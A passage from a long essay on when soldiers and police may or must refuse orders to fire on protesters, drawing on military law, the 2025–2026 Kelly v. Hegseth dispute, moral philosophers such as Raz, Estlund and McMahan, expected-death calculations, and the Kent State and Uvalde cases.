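| It was unlawful, but not obviously | He usually has a defence, unless he knew | He should be acquitted, but he has to overcome the presumption that the order was lawful |
| It was manifestly unlawful | The court can convict him of the killing | He did what the law required |

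In the middle case the soldier may refuse but does not have to, and he is safer if he obeys. If he refuses, he risks a court deciding months later, with facts he did not have, that he was wrong. In the United States, disobeying an officer can bring a long prison sentence or, in wartime, the death penalty. Some organisations give soldiers legal advice by telephone, but that is little help to someone with ten minutes to decide.

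Whether an order is obviously unlawful also depends on the job of the person who receives it. Some of the American guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq pleaded superior orders, and a general had approved a few of the forbidden methods. Ford argues that this defense could not help them, because soldiers who guard prisoners should know the rules for treating them. By the same reasoning, a riot policeman has less excuse than an infantry conscript for not knowing when he may fire on a crowd.

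### Is the test too lenient?

The legal scholar Mark Osiel, who wrote a long study of the subject in 1998, thinks the manifest-illegality rule excuses too much. In a sentence Colangelo quotes, Osiel explains that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier "must exercise situational judgment" to discover that it is unlawful. But the lawfulness of a killing often depends on the situation. The rule therefore excuses many killings that a careful soldier could have recognised as wrong, though it does not excuse massacres of prisoners. It may also lead soldiers to stop thinking about any order that is not an obvious atrocity.

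Osiel would prefer to ask whether the soldier's mistake about the order was reasonable in the circumstances. He doubts this test would ruin discipline, since modern armies already rely on junior soldiers to use their judgment in battle.

Defenders of the existing rule worry about what soldiers would do if it changed. Colangelo thinks military command would break down if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. Soldiers often have little time and less information than their superiors, and a court judging whether they acted reasonably may be too influenced by the outcome. A clear rule is also easier to teach.

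Their case is stronger for battle than for crowd control. A soldier who hesitates under artillery fire may get his comrades killed, and he usually can't see why his commander wants a hill taken. A soldier facing a crowd can often see whether the person in his sights is threatening anyone. Osiel's test would probably do less harm in crowd control, especially for police officers, whose training should already include these judgments. But police can also come under sudden attack, and a court would have to make fair allowance for fear and confusion.

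### Refusing to deploy

Soldiers who refuse to deploy to a protest are in a much weaker legal position than soldiers who deploy but refuse to shoot. Boarding a plane or guarding a street is not usually a crime, even if the soldier suspects that someone will later give a criminal order.

American courts have been firm about this when soldiers challenge the legality of a war. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to go to Iraq because he thought the war illegal. A military judge would not let him present that argument, ruling that the decision to deploy soldiers was a political question. The army eventually discharged him under other than honourable conditions. Ford adds that an order can't be obviously illegal when there are plausible arguments on both sides.

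US law also does not let soldiers refuse a particular order on grounds of conscience, because it recognises conscientious objectors only if they oppose all war. In an article for The Conversation, a military lawyer applies this rule to the National Guard soldiers who helped to clear protesters from Lafayette Park in Washington in 2020. Some were troubled by the mission, but that gave them no right to refuse it. The lawyer points out that the same rule prevented soldiers who believed in segregation from refusing President Eisenhower's order to integrate the schools in Little Rock, Arkansas.

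A deployment can itself be unlawful. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had unlawfully taken control of California's National Guard to respond to protests in Los Angeles, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. When judges disagree, a court is unlikely to find that the illegality should have been obvious to a private.

These rules would have done little to help General Xu or the soldiers at Fort Hood. Yet early objections can be valuable, because a platoon that never reaches the square can't fire on the people there. The law doesn't protect people who object at that stage from punishment.

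A general who refuses an order from the president may be harder to prosecute than a lieutenant who refuses one from the general. Maurer points out that the main American offences of disobedience cover orders from members of the armed forces, but the president is a civilian. The president can still dismiss the general and appoint someone more willing to obey.

### The American dispute over illegal orders

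On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence services released a video telling serving personnel that they could refuse illegal orders. By then the administration had sent National Guard troops into several American cities and begun killing people on boats that it said were smuggling drugs. The video did not name a specific order. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

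Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then tried to punish one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. Hegseth said Kelly was the only one still under the Pentagon's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his rank and pension. In the letter of censure, he accused Kelly of calling lawful operations illegal and advising troops to refuse orders connected with them.

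Kelly's lawyers replied that the video had repeated a settled principle of military law. According to Rizzo, in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*, they accepted that orders are presumed lawful, except patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025), the lawyer Philip Lacovara went further, arguing that troops must disobey unlawful orders and that the boat strikes were unlawful.

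The administration has so far lost in court. In February 2026 a grand jury refused to indict the six lawmakers. Two days later, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked Hegseth's measures against Kelly. He found in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that Kelly would probably win his claim that Hegseth had punished him for protected speech. Hegseth appealed. Cole (2026), in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*, reported that two of the three judges seemed to side with Kelly at the May hearing. One of them noted that the naval academy teaches the same principle. They also told the government's lawyer that the video did not appear to advise disobeying lawful orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The appeal was apparently still pending in mid-September,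 when RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described the case as active.

Judge Leon ruled on what a retired officer may say, not on which orders are illegal. Soldiers on active duty have much less freedom to speak. His opinion cites a Supreme Court case that upheld the court-martial of an army captain for urging soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. So a lieutenant may be safe in refusing an unlawful order, but takes a serious risk by telling other platoons to ignore orders that turn out to be lawful.

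The lawmakers were right about the principle, but they did not explain in the video that courts presume orders to be lawful, or what might happen to a soldier who wrongly refused one. One of the disputed operations comes close to a textbook case of an illegal order. News reports said that on 2 September 2025 American forces carried out a second strike to kill survivors clinging to a wrecked boat. Kelly said that this seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused the order. Colangelo notes that the Pentagon's legal manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

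### How to classify the order in the square

The order to clear the square with live fire is manifestly unlawful. The lieutenant can see that without knowing everything headquarters knows, and the order closely resembles the one at Kafr Qasim.

A court might have more sympathy for a private at the end of the line, who hears only the lieutenant's command to fire and thinks that someone ahead is shooting. He loses that excuse if he can see that the people in front of him are unarmed and sitting down. The lieutenant would have no excuse, since he heard the whole order, and he would also be responsible for passing it on.

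Small changes in the order's wording could change whether the lieutenant must refuse it. An order to shoot the man with the gun would not be manifestly unlawful, because the lieutenant would have to see what the man was doing to know whether shooting him was lawful. If headquarters told the lieutenant to clear the square using "necessary force", he could obey without shooting anybody, so he would have no duty to refuse. But he would have a poor defence if he fired on the crowd, because nobody had ordered him to.

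## Whether an order changes what is right to do

When a court acquits a lieutenant for obeying an unlawful order, it leaves open whether he did wrong. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, one of the king's soldiers says that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience "wipes the crime of it out of us". The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006), points out that this soldier is claiming a justification, not just an excuse. A person with a justification has done no wrong, while a person with an excuse has done wrong but deserves less blame for it, or none. Christopher Kutz also distinguishes between whether a soldier had a duty to obey, whether he is culpable, and whether a court may punish him.

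Most philosophers who write about orders have in mind soldiers whose government sends them to fight an unjust war. Their arguments for obedience may not apply to armed agents ordered to use lethal force against civilians in a city square.

### Obeying in order to act better

Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential modern accounts of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons he already has by following that person's directives than by using his own judgment. For example, a lieutenant already has good reason to keep ambulances moving through a city. If headquarters can see every street from a helicopter, he will do this better by following its directions than by guessing which streets are blocked.

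Raz thought that such an order replaces the lieutenant's own weighing of the arguments. The lieutenant may consider whether the order is wise, but he should not act on his conclusion, because if he checked every order he would lose the benefit of having someone better placed decide. Raz therefore thought that authorities are pointless unless their decisions are "binding even if mistaken" (quoted in Massimo Renzo, *Fighting Unjust Wars*, 2025), though he added that some mistakes may disqualify a decision.

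In Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), a soldier is ordered to commandeer a tradesman's van, and a friend gives him good reasons not to. The soldier answers that it isn't for him to decide, but admits that he should refuse an order to commit an atrocity. Raz also distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, though the error may be small. He took no position on whether clearly wrong orders bind. But an authority could still do its job if they didn't bind, because people can spot such errors without repeating its work.

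The order to clear the square with live fire is both a clear mistake and an enormous one. It also fails Raz's main test. The lieutenant already has a very strong reason not to kill people who threaten nobody. Headquarters may know more than he does about a bomb across town, but he can better judge whether the woman sitting ten metres away is about to hurt anyone.

Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, objects that Raz's account does not allow a nurse to disobey a doctor even when the nurse is justifiably sure that the prescribed pill will kill the patient. This may be slightly unfair to Raz, who makes an exception for some mistakes but left others to work out how far it extends.

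### A fair procedure that makes a mistake

David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), imagines a jailer called Jason who has watched a trial on television. The jury was honest and the rules were fair, but the jurors ignored evidence that cleared the defendant, who now faces twenty years in prison. Jason could let him escape without anyone knowing it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason must keep him in jail, even though the prisoner suffers an injustice. He also thinks Elizabeth, an executioner, must execute a fairly convicted man she can see is innocent, provided that death would have been a just punishment if he were guilty.

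According to Estlund, these orders bind because somebody has made an honest and competent attempt to find out whether the harm is just. He tests this by imagining that citizens vote on whom to imprison, for any reason they like. The procedure is fair in a way, because everyone gets one vote, including the defendant, but nobody is trying to establish guilt. A jailer would have no good reason to imprison the people this vote sent him. Estlund extends the argument to war, claiming that if a democracy debates a war openly and enters it by honest mistake, its soldiers should fight, even those who can see the mistake.

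Estlund limits the authority of orders to what he calls a range of error. An order loses its authority if it is not even close to a just response to the facts as the authority states them, or if the authority's view of those facts is not even close to reasonable. No court could oblige Jason to torture a prisoner, and he would have no duty to jail people whom the government had rounded up for their inconvenient views. The legal philosopher David Luban told Estlund that this limit is very close to a German formula that figured in the trials of the East German border guards.

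The order in the square falls outside both parts of Estlund's account. Nobody has tried to find out whether any particular person there threatens anyone. Even if everything headquarters believed were true and a gunman stood in the crowd, killing the people around him would be far from a just response. The lieutenant is also an eyewitness, and Estlund allows that there may be an exception for a jailer who saw the crime and knows that the prisoner did not commit it.

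Estlund thinks soldiers should obey a state's decisions partly because citizens can challenge those decisions, and he lists protest and demonstration among the ways they do so. A government that has protesters shot therefore weakens one of the things that might have obliged its soldiers to obey.

### Civilian control of the army

Other arguments for obedience concern the elected government's control of the army. An army that obeys only when it agrees has a veto over that government. And if soldiers may refuse to fight a war they think is unjust, perhaps they may also start a war they think is just, even when the government has forbidden it. McMahan credits this second argument to Cheyney Ryan and to Daniel Zupan, an army colonel.

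McMahan replies that the two cases differ because one person can refuse to fight but cannot wage a war alone. War is also dangerous enough that soldiers should generally not begin one without proper authorisation. He also doubts that refusals do much damage, since governments have rarely had trouble finding people to fight, even in plainly unjust wars. Groups of Israeli soldiers refused to take part in the 1982 invasion of Lebanon and, twenty years later, to serve in the occupied territories. McMahan sees no sign that either refusal weakened the army's ability to defend the country, but his source is an article by two founders of the second group, who were not neutral.

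The civilian-control argument is good when soldiers dislike a lawful policy, but much weaker when a platoon declines to shoot people in a square. The government remains in office, keeps its army, and can still send police with shields. It has lost only the ability to use this platoon to kill these people. The argument is somewhat stronger for senior commanders, because a general who keeps the whole army in barracks may decide who rules the country, and some armies have then taken power themselves.

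Soldiers in volunteer armies have also promised to obey. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) denies that such a promise excuses soldiers or police who enforce unjust laws. Renzo helps explain why with the example of a man who promises to turn on a neighbour's garden sprinklers, then discovers that the switch will electrocute an old woman. The duty not to kill her overrides his promise. If he had known about the fault when he promised, he would never have had a duty to flip the switch. Likewise, an oath of obedience can't create a duty to do something that everyone involved knows to be a serious injustice.

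### The rights of the person in the crowd

McMahan's main objection to obedience is that an order cannot make someone liable to be killed. A person is liable if he has lost, by his own conduct, the right not to be killed in a given situation, for example by attacking someone unjustly. The person a soldier is ordered to kill took no part in the commander's order, so the order cannot take away her right. In a later book, which Renzo quotes, McMahan calls the opposite view "a form of moral alchemy".

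McMahan accepts that institutions can sometimes require people to do what would otherwise be wrong, and he agrees with Estlund that a jailer shouldn't free a prisoner he believes to be innocent. But he finds it hard to accept that an executioner may kill a man she knows to be innocent if she could help him escape. Estlund answers that McMahan must then explain why death makes the difference, since twenty years in prison is also a terrible thing to do to an innocent person. One explanation is that a court can release a living prisoner when it discovers its mistake. Estlund sets this aside by supposing that nobody will ever clear the man's name, but real jailers, executioners and soldiers can't assume that.

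A duty to support one's country's institutions could hardly include letting soldiers shoot people for staying out after curfew. McMahan does concede that when an institution goes wrong, the injustice is smaller if the victims belong to the group it serves, particularly if they have benefited from it. This might seem to help a government that fires on its own people, because protesters usually belong to that group, while foreigners in an unjust war do not. Renzo similarly suggests that someone wrongly convicted by a legitimate court may have a duty to accept the sentence. But a convicted prisoner has had a trial and may have an appeal, and the protesters have had neither.

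He also holds that people do not lose their rights by justifiably defending themselves against an unjust attack. It follows that if a platoon fires unlawfully and the crowd fights back, the soldiers who fired can't justify further killing by saying they are now in danger. A soldier in the same platoon who has held his fire has a better claim to defend himself, although the people running at him may not be able to tell who fired.

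### A presumption in favour of obeying

Renzo seeks a position between Estlund and McMahan. He argues that a legitimate state acting in good faith gives its soldiers a real duty to obey even when it is mistaken, but that other duties can outweigh this one. A soldier should normally obey without weighing the merits of an order himself, but he may weigh them once he is justified in believing that the authority is mistaken and is sufficiently confident of it. The reasons against killing innocent people will then usually outweigh the duty to obey.

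This resembles the presumption of innocence, under which a judge must treat a defendant as innocent until the evidence reaches a set standard. Renzo thinks soldiers must examine an order more closely the more likely it is to be mistaken and the more harm a mistake would do, so they may not obey blindly. He also excludes many governments. A state that does not adequately protect its people's basic human rights has no authority to bind them, and a state that knowingly orders a serious injustice creates no duty to commit it.

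Under this account, a lieutenant whose government knows that the people in the square are harmless has no duty to fire. If the government honestly but mistakenly thinks they are dangerous, he has a duty to obey only for the few seconds it takes him to look at them and see that they are harmless.

Renzo's critics mostly attack his threshold. Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, objects that it depends on how confident the soldier is and gives no separate weight to how bad the result would be. A soldier who has good reason to think that obeying will help destroy civilisation, but is not quite confident enough, would have to obey. Renzo replies that disobedience could also end in disaster, if the soldier wrongly refuses to fight a war needed to save civilisation. This reply is fair for national defence but weaker for a platoon in a square where nobody has fired and the soldiers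 can watch for the gunman.

In *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), Luciano Venezia and Rodrigo Sánchez Brígido argue that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately separates the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that do not. The criticism is fair, since "not even close" and "sufficiently confident" are both vague, though the vagueness matters less for an order to shoot people who are sitting down.

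### Police officers and soldiers

The philosopher Seumas Miller argues in *Shooting to Kill* (2016) that police officers and soldiers have different moral duties when they use lethal force. Soldiers fight together against an organised enemy, and usually only their commanders can see how one attack fits into the larger campaign. Police officers protect the rights of everyone in their jurisdiction, including the people they arrest, and should kill only as a last resort. Miller also stresses the tradition, strongest in countries with English common law, that a constable's powers belong to his office. The constable answers to the law for how he uses them and cannot leave that judgment to a superior.

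If Miller is right, the arguments for deference apply much better to soldiers in battle than to police at a protest. A soldier the government sends to control a crowd is doing a police officer's job, and it would be odd if he kept a soldier's reasons for deferring to his commander. Many police forces are organised far more like armies than Miller's constable suggests, which may explain why their members obey but does not give them any better reason to shoot.

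### "Someone else will do it"

A soldier may think that his refusal would save nobody, because the man next to him will fire. Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit must count his share of the total harm, even if no one could detect that share.

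Thirty soldiers who fire into a crowd are in a worse moral position than the bandits, since each bullet may kill someone. Nobody may ever know who killed whom, as the inquiry in Nepal found, but this lack of proof does not make what each soldier did less wrong.

The possibility that someone else will replace a soldier who refuses is a harder problem than shared harm. Suppose the lieutenant is certain that his captain will relieve him and that the next officer will give the same command. Glover thought that in such cases much depends on side effects, such as the influence of one person's refusal on others. These effects can be large. Finding another officer takes time, during which the crowd may leave or headquarters may reconsider. The new officer may also refuse, just as some officers near Kafr Qasim let latecomers go home despite having the same order as Lieutenant Dahan.

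If there were no side effects, someone who cared only about results would have little objection to firing. Bernard Williams thought this view missed something. In his best-known example, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where an army captain is about to have twenty randomly chosen villagers shot to discourage protests against the government. The captain offers Jim, as his guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise Pedro, one of the captain's men, will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

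Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. He objected to the idea that this was obvious, as if it made no difference whether Jim or Pedro did the killing. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. If Jim declines, Pedro will have killed the villagers, and it would be misleading to say simply that Jim brought about their deaths.

Jim has a much stronger argument for shooting than the soldier who expects to be replaced if he refuses. Jim would save nineteen people, and the man he shot would have died anyway. The soldier who fires because somebody else would saves nobody. He might have an argument like Jim's if he stayed at his post to spoil the operation, but then he would be trying not to hit anyone.

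### "I did not know"

A soldier can be ignorant of the facts, for example if he mistakes a camera for a rifle, or ignorant of morality, if he knows exactly whom he is shooting but wrongly thinks it is right.

Ignorance of the facts excuses only if the mistake was reasonable, and McMahan argues that this standard rises with the stakes. Someone may believe a weather forecast without checking it, but before killing a stranger they must have made some effort to find out whether doing so is permissible. McMahan thinks that deferring to the government is seldom good enough in war, since governments often lie about why they are fighting. He also warns that being too generous to soldiers who trust their officers might permit a soldier to kill harmless children because an officer suspected that they were child soldiers.

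The lieutenant can learn a lot in ten minutes. He can ask the soldier who reported the gunman exactly what he saw, look through binoculars, and ask headquarters what it knows and how. If someone raises a weapon, the lieutenant may have only a second to decide, and it is then reasonable for him to check much less. If he deliberately avoids looking so that he can later say he didn't know, his ignorance doesn't excuse him.

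Philosophers disagree more deeply about whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. Gideon Rosen has argued since 2003 that a person who does wrong because of a false moral belief is to blame only if he is to blame for holding the belief. One of his examples is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East who had never met anyone who questioned slavery. Elizabeth Harman replied in "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011) that people who hold such beliefs often care too little about those they hurt, which is itself a good reason to blame them.

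The East German border guards are a test case for this dispute, though neither side's argument makes the shooting any less wrong. Rosen's argument supports leniency towards a guard brought up to see fugitives as criminals. Harman's argument seems better when the guard has an unarmed person in his sights and can see what the bullets will do.

### "They would have shot me"

Dražen Erdemović was 23 and serving in the Bosnian Serb army in July 1995, when his unit went to a farm near Srebrenica to shoot Muslim prisoners who arrived by the busload. He said that when he objected, his comrades told him he could line up with the prisoners if he felt sorry for them. He joined the shooting, and estimated that his unit killed about 1,200 people that day and that he killed about 70 of them. Later the same day, he refused to help kill several hundred more prisoners in a nearby town.

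Erdemović confessed and pleaded guilty at the Yugoslavia tribunal. In 1997 its appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, two of the judges in the majority, found no settled international rule and thought the law should put the protection of innocent people first. They also expected soldiers to withstand threats better than civilians. A new panel later sentenced him to five years in prison.

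The dissenting judges, Antonio Cassese and Ninian Stephen, would have allowed the defence in rare cases. Cassese required that the threat to the soldier's life be immediate and unavoidable, that the soldier not have put himself in that position voluntarily, and that the crime not be out of proportion to the threat. Killing an innocent person to save oneself would normally fail the last condition. But if the prisoners would have died whatever Erdemović did, his refusal would only have added his own death to theirs, and Cassese did not think criminal law should require that sacrifice.

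Cassese's argument combines the threat to Erdemović with the claim that someone else would have fired. Erdemović survived refusing that evening, which makes his case look weaker, but it doesn't show that he could have refused safely at the farm, where the men with rifles were already shooting.

McMahan says that threats can't justify killing an innocent person. A man who will be killed unless he kills a stranger has no more right to take her life than a patient with a failing heart has to kill her for a transplant. The threat may still excuse him, in rough proportion to its severity. McMahan's view seems right about Erdemović. The killings were wrong, and anyone who has never faced that choice will struggle to say how much blame he deserves. The dissent was probably also right that a court should first have established what would have happened if he had refused. The Rome Statute, adopted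 the following year, recognises duress as a defence and makes no explicit exception for killing.

Few soldiers at a protest face anything like this. Most of those who refuse risk prison, dismissal or the loss of a pension. These penalties are serious, and a conscript with a family to feed deserves some sympathy, but they are too small to excuse killing someone.

### Where the disagreement remains

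Raz, Estlund and Renzo defend obedience, but none of them gives the lieutenant a reason to fire on the crowd. They still disagree with McMahan about orders that are less obviously wrong.

Suppose headquarters orders a lieutenant to shoot a photographer on a roof. Headquarters has reasonable grounds for thinking he is a sniper, but the lieutenant can't tell. Estlund thinks a soldier in this position might have to obey after raising any doubts. Renzo thinks the soldier should look into it first, then obey if he still has no good reason to think headquarters is wrong. McMahan thinks a soldier who is uncertain should presume against killing. At a protest, the policing rules are closer to McMahan's view, because they require an official who shoots to have good reason to believe there is a threat.

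The philosophers also disagree about whether the lieutenant wrongs the photographer if he shoots after a proper inquiry. Estlund thinks that only the state wrongs the photographer. Renzo thinks that the lieutenant acts permissibly but still wrongs him, so the lieutenant should feel regret and may owe the photographer's family an apology. Kutz thinks that a soldier whose duties conflict like this may do wrong whichever way he decides.

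On both Estlund's and Renzo's views, a national guard soldier in a democracy probably has a moral duty to obey a lawful order to deploy to protect a building, even if the soldier dislikes the mission. General Xu served a government that allowed neither free elections nor open debate, so it is hard to see how either philosopher could conclude that he owed it obedience, even when it only ordered him to move his troops.

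## Comparing the risk of waiting with the risk of firing

The lieutenant in the square should refuse to fire on the crowd, but the man who may have a gun is a harder problem. The lieutenant can order a shot, rule one out, or delay by keeping a rifle trained on the man while somebody finds out more.

A soldier who holds his fire can usually still shoot a minute later, but he can't undo a killing. This is a good reason to wait, though not a decisive one, because if the suspect does attack, the deaths he causes can't be undone either. The decision also depends on how likely he is to attack in the meantime and whether the soldiers will learn anything by watching him.

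### Firing now or never firing

Suppose first that the lieutenant must either have a marksman shoot now or give up the idea of shooting. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the man is about to start killing people.
- *a* is the number of people he will kill if nobody stops him.
- *s* is the chance that a shot stops him in time.
- *b* is the number of bystanders the soldiers can expect to kill.
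- *k* is the chance that the man dies if they shoot at him.

Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the same situation arose many times. If the soldiers never fire, they can expect *p* × *a* innocent deaths. If they fire, they can expect to kill *b* bystanders. They may also kill the man when he is harmless, which adds (1 − *p*)*k*, or fail to stop him when he is not, which adds *p*(1 − *s*)*a*. Counting all innocent deaths equally, and leaving out the death of a real attacker, firing is better than never firing only if

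*b* + (1 − *p*)*k* < *p* × *s* × *a*

The left side is the number of innocent people the soldiers expect to kill, and the right side is the number they expect to save.

Suppose *a* is 3, *s* is 0.7, *k* is 0.8, and one aimed shot kills 0.2 bystanders on average. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the square could measure the real ones. With the invented numbers, an aimed shot is better than never firing if *p* is above about 0.34.

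Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. If each death the soldiers cause counts three times as much as a death they fail to prevent, *p* must be above 0.67. If the two kinds of death count equally but a real attacker's death counts too, the threshold is about 0.48. So people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether a 50% chance is enough.

They could not reasonably disagree about a volley. If the platoon can expect to kill four bystanders by firing into the part of the crowd where the man is standing, the lieutenant would be killing four innocent people to save about two, even if he were certain the man was a gunman. No value of *p* can justify that, so he does not need to learn more about the man before refusing the order.

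### Watching before deciding

Suppose the lieutenant estimates *p* at 0.3 based on one unconfirmed report. An aimed shot now would result in 1.03 expected deaths, and never firing would result in 0.90. These figures are close enough that a small change in any of the guesses could reverse their order.

Watching the man is much better than either. Suppose the soldiers can keep him in view until the facts are clear, and that a real attacker has a 5% chance of starting before then. If the man is harmless, nobody dies. If he is an attacker, the soldiers shoot him, with 1.1 expected deaths, made up of 0.2 bystanders and, because the shot may fail, 0.9 victims. There is a 30% chance that he is an attacker, so this contributes 0.33 expected deaths. The chance that he kills three people first adds another 0.045. The total is under 0.38, which slightly overstates the expected deaths from waiting because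 it allows for as many as six victims.

Waiting becomes less attractive as the lieutenant grows surer that the man is an attacker:

| Chance that he is an attacker | Cost of firing now | Cost of never firing | Cost of watching first | Watching beats firing now if his chance of attacking first is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.80 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 2.70 | 1.13 | 4% |

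Waiting keeps the soldiers from shooting a harmless man and the people around him. When he is almost certainly dangerous, waiting has little benefit, and even a small risk that he attacks first outweighs that benefit.

Soldiers can rarely be certain, but they often don't need to be. Suppose a soldier with binoculars can tell an attacker from a harmless man nine times out of ten. If he reports an attacker, *p* rises from 0.3 to about 0.79, which is above even the stricter threshold of 0.67. If he reports a harmless man, *p* falls to about 0.05. Either way, the lieutenant now knows what to do. Information is worth waiting for only if it could change what the soldiers do. A second soldier who says he sees a gun only because he heard the first one say so adds little information.

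### What the calculation leaves out

A value of *p* above 0.34 does not make a shot lawful. Policing rules require an imminent threat and usually a warning. If *p* is 0.4, the man is still more likely to be harmless than not, so a soldier could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the man was about to kill someone.

The calculation also counts the man as one life among several. If he is harmless, he has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and he might reasonably object that soldiers must not kill him on a 40% chance just because the expected outcome is better. Counting each death the soldiers cause as three is a crude way to allow for this objection.

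The comparison also leaves out some practical matters. The marksman can lose a clear view while waiting, which lowers *s*. A frightened soldier will probably overestimate *p*. One shot may start a stampede, or make other soldiers think the platoon is under attack and fire too. The lieutenant also has choices other than firing, watching and doing nothing.

### Kent State, 1970

On 4 May 1970 soldiers of the Ohio National Guard killed four students at Kent State University and wounded nine. The unrest had begun three days earlier, after the United States invaded Cambodia. People broke shop windows in the town, and the next night somebody burned down a military training building on the campus. Lewis and Hensley estimate in *The May 4 Shootings at Kent State University* that about 3,000 people had gathered by noon on 4 May, half of them spectators. The active protesters mainly objected to the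 Guard's presence.

The Guard's commander, General Robert Canterbury, ordered the crowd to disperse. People shouted and threw rocks in response, so he told his men to load their rifles, and they fired tear gas and marched forward. The crowd retreated over a hill. Most of the guardsmen followed and ended up on a fenced sports field, where they stayed for about ten minutes while people kept shouting abuse and throwing rocks at them. Some guardsmen knelt and aimed, but nobody fired.

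The guardsmen then marched back up the hill. At the top, 28 of the more than 70 suddenly turned and fired between 61 and 67 shots in 13 seconds. Many fired into the air or the ground, but a few fired straight into the crowd. By then, the Guard had already dispersed most of the protesters and onlookers (National Park Service, 2021).

The guardsmen said that the demonstrators were advancing on them and that they feared for their lives. Most of the people they hit were far enough away to make this hard to accept. The nearest of the dead, Jeffrey Miller, was about 80 metres away. The other three were 100 to 120 metres away, and one of them, Sandra Scheuer, had been walking to class. The wounded were between 18 and 230 metres away. Someone 18 metres away can throw a dangerous stone, but one of the two students at that distance was standing still with his middle finger raised.

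The guardsmen had just spent ten minutes in a worse position without shooting anyone, and they were leaving it. If they believed they were in danger at the top of the hill, a few more seconds of looking would probably have shown most of them that the people they were aiming at were too far away to hurt them.

Historians disagree about whether the guardsmen misread the threat at all. Some argue that a group of them agreed on the sports field to fire. Others find too little evidence for that but still reject the guardsmen's claim of self-defence. *What Happened At Kent State?* (Baumann, 2024) reviews a book in which a retired Guard sergeant, Michael McManus, says that he unintentionally set off the volley. If he is right, some of the other guardsmen may have been reacting to gunfire from their own side.

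The Scranton Commission, which investigated the shootings, called them "unnecessary, unwarranted, and inexcusable". But a federal judge threw out the criminal case against eight guardsmen in 1974, and a civil jury cleared all the defendants the following year. An appeals court then ordered a new civil trial, and in 1979 Ohio settled the case for $675,000. In a statement accompanying the settlement, the defendants said that some guardsmen "may have believed in their own minds that their lives were in danger".

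The guardsmen's lives really were in danger just after the shooting. Many students were angry enough to attack them despite the rifles, and Lewis and Hensley have little doubt that the Guard would then have fired again and killed many more people. A group of university teachers led by Professor Glenn Frank asked the Guard's leaders to let them talk to the students. They pleaded for about 20 minutes, and the students left. The threat was more serious than it had been on the hill, yet waiting still worked because the teachers used the time to end the confrontation.

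### Uvalde, 2022

At Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, police officers waited for more than an hour while a gunman held 33 pupils and three teachers in two connected classrooms. He killed 19 children and two teachers. Garland, in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Justice Department’s Report*, gave this sequence of events for 24 May 2022:

| Time | What happened |
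|---|---|
| 11:33 | The gunman enters the school and starts shooting into the classrooms |
| Within minutes | Eleven officers arrive inside; five advance, he fires, fragments hit two of them, and all retreat |
| 11:40 | A single officer's further attempts to approach have ended |
| 11:44 | The gunman fires again |
| 11:56 | An officer tells his commanders that his wife, a teacher in the classrooms, has been shot |
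| 12:10 | A child in one of the classrooms telephones the emergency services and stays on the line for 16 minutes |
| 12:21 | The gunman fires four more shots |
| 12:48 | Officers begin to enter; they kill him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived |

American police distinguish between an active shooter, who is killing people or trying to, and a barricaded subject, who has shut himself in. They move in on an active shooter immediately, but they usually surround a barricaded subject, negotiate and wait for specialists. The first officers at Uvalde treated the gunman as an active shooter, but after they retreated, police began treating him as a barricaded subject. *Justice Department Releases Report on its Critical Incident Review of the Response* calls their failure to keep treating him as an active shooter the most significant failure of the day.

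Waiting makes sense with a barricaded subject because he, like the man in the square, may not be about to kill anyone. At Uvalde the police already knew that the gunman was killing people, so *p* was practically 1. Waiting could not spare a harmless man, and the wounded children needed help urgently. According to Education Week's *‘Cascade of Failures’ in Response to Uvalde School Shooting, Investigation Finds* (2024), Garland said that people would have survived if the police had gone straight after the gunman.

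The officers also waited while they asked for more people and equipment, and for keys to a door that was probably unlocked. Waiting for shields and specialists is sometimes sensible, because they can improve the chance of stopping a gunman and keep officers alive. But according to the federal report, as quoted in American School & University's *Justice Department report finds significant failures in police response*, once someone has shot people and is in a room with more of them, officers must try to get in "regardless of the equipment and personnel available".

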